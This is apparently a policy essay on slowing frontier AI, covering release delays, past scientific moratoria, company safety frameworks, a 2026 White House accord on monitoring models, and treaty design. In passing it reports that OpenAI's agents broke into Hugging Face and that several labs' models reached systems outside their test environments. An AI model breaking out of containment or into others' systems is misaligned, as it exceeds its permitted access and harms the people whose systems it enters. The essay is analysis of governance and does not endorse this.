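Chip safeguards are also years away from covering most hardware. Gomes accepts that existing chips would stay in use without them during a long transition, and that limiting access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. This narrower position is sound. Restrictions work poorly where users can easily find a substitute, so governments that impose them should also offer a legal, supervised way to use the technology.

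### What a six-month gap buys

Suppose a company trains a model in January that is much better at hacking than any before it, and open models are six months behind. If nobody steals the weights, withholding them instead of publishing them at once would keep this ability from attackers until July, when another developer publishes an equivalent model.

Whether six months is enough depends on how long defenders need. Their exposure afterwards is the time before they get access to the model, plus the time they need to repair their systems, minus the gap. The repair times below are illustrative assumptions.

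| System | Repair time | Exposed if defenders start at once | Exposed if they start two months late | Exposed if they start late and the gap is four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 2 months | None | None | None |
| Company servers | 5 months | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| Hospital equipment that needs replacing | 24 months | 18 months | 20 months | 22 months |

Giving defenders early access helps as much as extending the gap by the same length of time, and a company can do it without anyone else's agreement. It could give the makers of widely used software access to the model as soon as it recognises the danger, before selling the model to the public.

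Defenders then have to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Delays in installing fixes have become more dangerous. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers need to release updates sooner after a fix becomes public or keep fixes private until the update is ready. Hospitals and others with equipment they can't update in time should use the months to disconnect it from the internet or protect it in other ways.

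By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot would probably have gained no more than three months by withholding the weights alone, and less if another Chinese company was closer. That delay could still be useful if defenders had nearly finished their repairs. A company in this position could announce the release date for its weights well in advance, let government institutes test the model first, and commit to waiting if the tests revealed a danger that defenders could remove within a few months.

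For some dangers, such as practical help with making biological weapons, defenders may have no equivalent of a software update. If so, delaying a release by a few months postpones the harm without giving anyone a way to prevent it.

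## Getting researchers and companies to accept common limits

A developer has more reason to hold back a dangerous model if it expects its rivals to do the same. Laws and treaties can create that expectation, but scientists have sometimes done so with only a norm of restraint.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how norms spread. At first, a few committed people try to persuade others. Once enough actors have accepted the norm (among states, usually about a third), the rest join quickly, often to protect their reputations, and eventually people follow it out of habit. In science, the first persuaders are usually respected experts who propose a limit. Funders and journals then support and publish only work that respects it, and people who break it lose grants, jobs or even their freedom.

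### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. The US National Academy of Sciences later asked him to lead a committee on the dangers of recombinant DNA.

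In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could decide how to proceed. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. Only a handful of laboratories could do such work then, as Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, and some of their leaders had signed the letter. The signatories were stopping their own experiments too, so it was hard to accuse them of holding back competitors.

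About 140 researchers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted to resume work without new rules. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that most participants also valued their freedom but eventually accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

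The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, filtered air and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be done yet.

The NIH, the American health research agency, based its June 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research on the meeting's statement. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment. They applied to anyone who received NIH money, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and had to resign as head of his division. By then the NIH was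 relaxing the rules, because years of experiments had caused none of the feared accidents.

The pause therefore tested scientists' restraint only briefly. They waited about seven months for the meeting and then worked under rules that became easier to follow. If the danger had been real and the restrictions had lasted for decades, more researchers might have broken them.

### What Asilomar left out

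The historian Luis Campos, whom Cernea Clark quotes, distinguishes three ways of remembering Asilomar: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist attempt to avoid outside regulation. Some evidence supports the third view. Almost all the participants were scientists, and the public had no say. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a central technique. Cobb argues that the scientists' rules would have looked self-serving if the patent application had become public in time.

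The public soon demanded a say anyway. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, told scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to explain their work in plain English at a public hearing. A citizens' board examined the risks, and the city passed binding rules. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports that the biotechnology company Biogen then chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because its rules were clear and enforceable. One company's choice is weak evidence that regulation attracts investment, but it shows that companies don't always oppose limits.

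The organisers also left out biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty seemed to have dealt with, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret programme to develop them. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The norm protected people from accidents in well-meaning laboratories but did nothing to stop a government willing to develop weapons in secret.

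### The breach in human genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and its descendants carry the change. At an international summit in Washington in 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe enough and society broadly agreed on its use. They did not say who would decide when these conditions were met. In 2017 a report from the US national academies said that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions.

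In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had cited the 2017 report to support his work. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

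The punishment strengthened the norm, but it came after the children were born. Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's plans. Some advised him to stop, but none alerted the public or the authorities. A norm needs people who will report a breach in time, and scientists who learn of one in confidence may hesitate to report it, especially if they don't know whom to tell.

In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing for a fixed period, after which each country could decide for itself. No treaty followed. Cobb notes that heritable editing is illegal in most countries and that later international summits have opposed it. But investors have begun to test the norm. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. It said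 it would not try to start a pregnancy until research had shown this, but the company has a large financial interest in concluding that the technique is ready.

### Mirror life and a norm made in advance

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand, but all known life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains why this could be dangerous. Antibiotics and human antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect it. It could therefore spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

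Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the warning that changed the field came in December 2024, when 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody pursue research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. As in 1974, some of them were giving up their own projects. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Ireland reports that no group is now known to be trying to build one, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

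Scientists have given up little through this restraint so far, because mirror life is still a distant possibility. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that its creation is 10 to 30 years away. Scientists will be giving up more as the parts become available. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already built several of these parts, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and that further progress could let more people attempt a whole organism.

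Experts disagree about how far the limit should extend. In October 2025, Gillum and colleagues polled about 125 scientists, biosafety officers and policy specialists at a workshop on mirror life. Of those polled, 27 per cent favoured a ban on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed one and 42 per cent were unsure. However, 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. The organisers reported a rough consensus that attempts to build self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. The poll only weakly supports this, although some participants may have wanted scientists to refrain voluntarily without a formal ban.

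The participants agreed more readily that work on single mirror molecules should continue, because these molecules last longer in the body and could make good medicines. The hardest cases are in between, such as a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. For these, participants suggested "evidence gates", scientific milestones where work would stop for a review. Scientists can accept a gate more easily than a ban because they might still get permission to continue. But reviewers would have to be willing to refuse permission to a laboratory that had spent years reaching the gate.

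In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers wanted a broader group than in 1975. About a fifth of participants were younger researchers, some represented Indigenous peoples, and others came from China and developing countries, which had not taken part in the first meeting. But the group was too diverse to adopt a common position even on each of its five themes. Participants instead drafted appeals, called entreaties, and published those that at least a tenth of them endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* lists 27, including one that condemns biological weapons. About 30 signatures are enough to start a discussion but not to establish a norm. The 1975 meeting could reach a decision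 in four days partly because it excluded most of the people affected and partly because it had a single question to answer. A new meeting could include those people and still limit itself to one question.

### Norms in war

Norms are easy to respect when they require little sacrifice, so the best evidence that they work comes from cases where restraint was difficult, including in war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999 that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or, in 1991, against Iraq, although neither could have responded in kind. She attributes the restraint partly to a nuclear taboo, a widespread belief that using these weapons is wrong regardless of their military value. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed in 1953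 that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, which suggests that they felt constrained by it.

Other political scientists think leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons mostly out of prudence. The weapons were often of little use against the targets available, and using them would have set a precedent for others. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the idea of a taboo in a survey experiment published in 2013. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a bomb. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent, just over half did.

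Sagan and Valentino published a harder test in 2017. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill two million.

These answers suggest that the American public does not see the prohibition as absolute. But respondents did not have to face the consequences of their choice, and a real president would hear from allies, generals and lawyers first. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery revisited the Iran experiment in 2020, support for bombing fell once the survey drew attention to the laws of war. The norm may therefore depend more on institutions that remind leaders of it than on public feeling. The surveys are also a reason not to put much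 weight on polls and petitions in favour of limits on AI, because people give up almost nothing by answering or signing one.

### Calls to limit AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. Most of the signatories did not train such models, so they were asking for limits on other people's work. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

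Two later appeals addressed governments. In September 2025, Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The call, supported by over 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. With less than a month left, they have not done so. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within days. The two conditions are very similar to those of the 2015 genome-editing summit and have the same weakness, since the statement does not say who would decide when developers had met them.

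*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but does not call for an immediate one. The signatories have more influence than most petitioners because their employers can't easily replace them, although the statement does not commit them to refuse any work.

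That summer OpenAI briefly paused its own model training after an accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can change course more quickly after an accident than in response to arguments, but its rivals still have no guidance on what to do next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than a series of separate decisions to slow down.

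In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already dissented. This appeal comes closer to the 1974 letter than any earlier one because the leaders were talking about their own work. Unlike Berg's group, they named no experiment that everyone would stop.

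### Companies' written commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Each company defines thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

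A framework is more precise than a petition, but each company writes its own, judges its own models and can change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from being the only company to hold back, but the least careful developer can then lower the standard for others, particularly if they all adopt the same clause.

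The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies one set of promises to several competitors. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow instructions. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

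In December the companies agreed to the dates listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

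Trump called the tech firms' accord to "self-police" AI development "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

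The accord's main weakness as a norm is that it calls for companies to check their controls but doesn't prohibit any model behavior or limit how fast development may go. A company could follow every step and still train a model that its own auditor considered unsafe. But outside auditors would give the public and governments a source of information other than the companies, and a common limit would be easier to add once those auditors were in place.

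### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

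The delay probably postponed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so they can use what they learn to improve the later model.

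Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period after training a new frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The delays would accumulate because every new model would have one. If Anthropic kept to this policy throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the forecasters expect it to postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

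Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same forecasting model. That forecasting model also relies on assumptions about a kind of automated research that nobody has yet observed. Still, it seems right that slowing one step of a process does little if the rest continues.

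Critics disagree with Amodei about what to do next. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and everyone would lose its benefits.

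They disagree partly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, an American lead over China of several months to a year leaves some room to slow down without an agreement. If it will take many years, as Lifland expects, that lead is too short, and American restraint can work only if China takes part.

Amodei also expects good practices to spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that cost little money to copy. A long delay is less likely to spread this way, because a company that copied it would give up revenue and its competitors would gain customers.

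### Which conditions of Asilomar are missing

AI only partly meets the conditions needed for a comparison with Asilomar, which supporters of an AI moratorium often cite as proof that scientists can stop themselves.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | A handful of laboratories | Many skilled laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others months behind |
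| Money at stake | Little, apart from one patent | Growing | Little, except in mirror medicines | Trillions of dollars |
| Who can punish a breach | Funders | Courts in many countries | Funders | No single body |
| Does containment help? | Yes | No, because the change is the product | Perhaps not enough | Partly, during testing |
| The line | Named experiments | Starting a pregnancy | Self-replicating organisms | None that all accept |

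The number of actors is the closest match. Few companies can train a frontier model, and their leaders know one another. But the group includes Chinese companies that did not sign the accord, and it grows as the cost of matching a given model falls. Open-weight models bring in many more people. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Rice University reports that within a month of publication, a user had added such data back and shared the result.

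The largest difference between recombinant DNA in 1975 and AI now is the money involved. In 1975 no company sold a product made with recombinant DNA. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's plan to sell shares set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Cobb concludes that once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to restrict a technology much. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, which were also a large business, suggests that this is too pessimistic. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, and an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

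Containment allowed biologists to resume their experiments while keeping the risk low. AI developers also test new models in isolated environments, but models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reached systems outside their test environments. Biologists could make insulin in a sealed tank and sell only the insulin, but most of the value of an AI model comes from letting it work with people and other computers, so even perfect isolation would help only for a while.

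AI also has no funder like the NIH. Investors and cloud companies control money and compute that developers need, but many of them profit from faster development. Governments are better placed to punish companies that break agreed limits. Until they do, a company that keeps its promises has to trust that its competitors are keeping theirs. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it proposed an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company thought all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was sincere. Companies can best answer such doubts by giving up something valuable in a way that outsiders can see.

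The history of mirror life suggests limiting something that nobody sells yet. For AI, one candidate is a system that designs and trains its successor without human understanding or control. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should build it. Like the 1974 letter, such a limit would leave most research untouched. But it would be harder to define than a limit on a biological experiment, because companies already use AI for much of the work and the human share could shrink gradually.

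A waiting period would be a clearer rule, since a company either used a new model for research before a certain date or did not. The six companies in the accord could all adopt the same period, publish the date on which they finish training each model, and have the auditors they are about to hire check when researchers first used it. They could start with 60 days, which is long enough to slow them somewhat but short enough that none would fall far behind a Chinese rival that did not wait.

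## Choosing the forum and the legal form of an agreement

A waiting period that six American companies adopt would not bind their Chinese competitors. Extending it to China would take an agreement between governments, which would have to decide who negotiates it and how binding to make it. Both choices affect speed, legitimacy (whether other states accept the agreement as fair) and depth (how much it requires beyond what states would do anyway).

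### Who negotiates

Two powers can usually agree fastest. For AI, the United States and China could also cover most of the problem, because together they have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union put forward in August 1967, and it was open for signature less than a year later. But other governments held out for changes to the drafts, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

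A small group of similar countries, such as the G7, can write more detailed rules, but Ho and colleagues warned that the group may then find it harder to enlist other countries. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) cites a UN count in which seven states had adopted all the existing documents on AI governance and 118 had adopted none.

A forum of all states has the most legitimacy, but its members have the most trouble agreeing on anything specific. Most such forums work by consensus, which gives every member a veto. If each state independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given clause, the chance that every state accepts it is 98 per cent for two states, 82 per cent for twenty, and 14 per cent for all 193 members of the United Nations. The true odds are better because real states bargain and follow their allies, but negotiators still learn to drop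 any clause that a state might refuse.

Deciding by vote instead of consensus removes each state's veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes the main variations, which include weighted votes, larger majorities for important decisions and permanent seats for some members. The United States and China would probably not accept one vote per state, because together they would cast only two of 193 votes on rules that mainly restrict their own companies.

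### How binding to make the agreement

Lawyers call binding agreements hard law and non-binding ones soft law. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat hardness as a matter of degree, which depends on whether states accept a legal obligation, how precise that obligation is, and whether they let an outside body interpret and apply it. A ratified treaty can therefore be fairly soft if its wording is loose and no outside body has the authority to interpret it.

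A declaration is the softest form. Ministers can agree on one in days and revise it the next year, and no parliament has to ratify it. But it may change little. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* surveyed experts and officials in four high-income countries eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy as a direct result. This is only the opinion of a few informed people, but it is what the theory of free-riding predicts, since following the code meant giving up staff these countries needed.

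Technical standards are also voluntary, but they can be very precise, and a government can later write them into law. But engineers have no special authority over political questions, such as how much risk the public should accept from a new model.

A framework treaty is a binding agreement that makes broad commitments and, in a UN definition quoted by *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), "leaves details to national legislation or other instruments". States can join before they agree on the hard parts, then add protocols, which are treaties on particular subjects. The ozone parties adopted their framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The process took far longer for tobacco. States began negotiating the WHO's tobacco convention in 1999 and adopted it in 2003. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing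 the commercial determinants of health*, they adopted a protocol on the illegal tobacco trade in 2012, and it came into force in 2018. If an AI protocol also took nineteen years from the start of talks, the technology it covered would almost certainly be out of date.

A treaty with fixed duties from the start offers the most depth. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, which deals with companies that make DNA to order, argues that such treaties give all suppliers the same rules, so careless ones cannot escape them. They can also protect a government that regulates, as when Uruguay relied heavily on the tobacco convention to defend its anti-smoking rules before an international tribunal. But negotiations can fail after years of work, or succeed only by stripping the treaty of its substance. To avoid a new negotiation, the DNA paper proposes that states clarify that the existing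 ban on biological weapons already obliges them to screen orders, although it concedes that even this would be hard to agree on at present.

### What the statistics show about treaties

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of law and global health, published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

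The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) to compare them. They had announced their main comparisons in advance in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made them less likely to pick out patterns that arose by chance.

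In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

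For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features that designers can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties tended to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. Studies that measured effects from the moment of signing found larger ones than studies that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that much of a treaty's influence may come from the negotiation itself, when officials persuade one another.

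These results have serious limits. There are over 250,000 treaties, and researchers study those with good data. A treaty that prevents a rare disaster leaves almost nothing to count, so the review offers little evidence about agreements on nuclear war, which are among the closest precedents for AI. A Z-statistic also measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how large it is, so a modest effect on trade, where data are plentiful, can look stronger than a large effect on torture.

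It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. States choose which treaties to join, and those that join may already have been improving, or may have joined because their problems were getting worse. The finding about enforcement has the same weakness, since governments probably accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply. Averages can also hide differences between treaties. Environmental treaties show no effect as a group, but they include the Montreal Protocol, which is widely considered a success.

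The review still gives good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work merely because it was binding, but it is weaker evidence that sanctions would make a treaty work if the main states did not want it.

### The tobacco convention as a test case

The tobacco convention should be a favourable case for treaties. By 2019 it bound 181 countries, and studies had shown that the policies it promotes, such as higher taxes and smoke-free workplaces, reduce smoking where governments fully apply them. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people worldwide smoked less than they would have without the treaty.

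The researchers could not assign countries to the treaty at random, so they used quasi-experiments, which estimate what would have happened without it. Their data covered 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. The simpler test checked whether the yearly change in cigarettes per adult shifted after the treaty was adopted in 2003. For the other, they estimated how each country's consumption before 2003 depended on its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. They then used those relationships to predict consumption after 2003 and compared the predictions with actual consumption.

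Neither test found that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline in smoking, which had begun around 1985. Measuring from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country gave the same result. But compared with the prediction, adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year after 2003, while those in Asia and in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

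One possible explanation is that poorer governments lacked the money and staff to apply the policies. Another is that tobacco companies moved their efforts to countries with weaker rules, which Hoffman and colleagues mention as a general risk of regulating in only some places. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also assumes that the link between smoking and factors such as income would have stayed the same after 2003, and because its data end in 2015, it could miss the effects of a treaty that worked very gradually.

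The second explanation is more worrying for AI. A cigarette factory is hard to move, but AI developers can rent computing power abroad, so an agreement that only some countries apply might move dangerous work to other countries without reducing it.

### Where governments negotiate about AI

By December 2026, governments had at least eight forums or initiatives for discussing AI, none of which can order a frontier developer to stop training a model.

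| Forum | Members | Form | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Meetings in Geneva (July 2026) and New York (May 2027) | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai | A council that can decide by vote |
| G7 and OECD processes | Mostly rich democracies | Principles, a code of conduct and a reporting framework | Voluntary reports by companies |
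| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations | None |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | Framework treaty | Binds states that ratify it |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Talks between governments | Whatever both accept |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories led by the United States | Non-binding declaration | Cooperation on chips and minerals |
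| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Proposal for 2027 | Undecided |

The AI summits began at Bletchley in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. That meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, and the next one, in Seoul, led to written promises from AI companies. Later summits in France and India covered broader themes. About sixty countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

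The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the European Union, has produced the only broad AI treaty with legal duties. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes about two years of negotiation before the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. To reach agreement, the negotiators let each state choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other measures of its own. Frontier developers are private companies, so a government that prefers light rules can join and change little.

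The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue's two co-chairs issued an 18-page summary in September. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), highlights child protection as a recurring theme and expects the next co-chairs to seek common understandings on priority areas. They have until 3 May 2027, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

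WAICO is China's project. It aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks after the founding ceremony (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

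The lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that WAICO's council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet and, if consensus fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If all 38 states ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them, fewer than half the members, could pass a decision. WAICO can therefore act more easily than a body in which every member has a veto. But the 20 members that had not supported such a decision might give it little weight, and China would find it fairly easy to assemble 18 votes.

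The United States and China also talk directly. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the trip, credits it with making the two countries' approach to AI issues more pragmatic. The two governments have since announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of incidents. This is the only forum limited to the two countries that could together slow frontier AI development, but a dialogue doesn't commit either country to anything.

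### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

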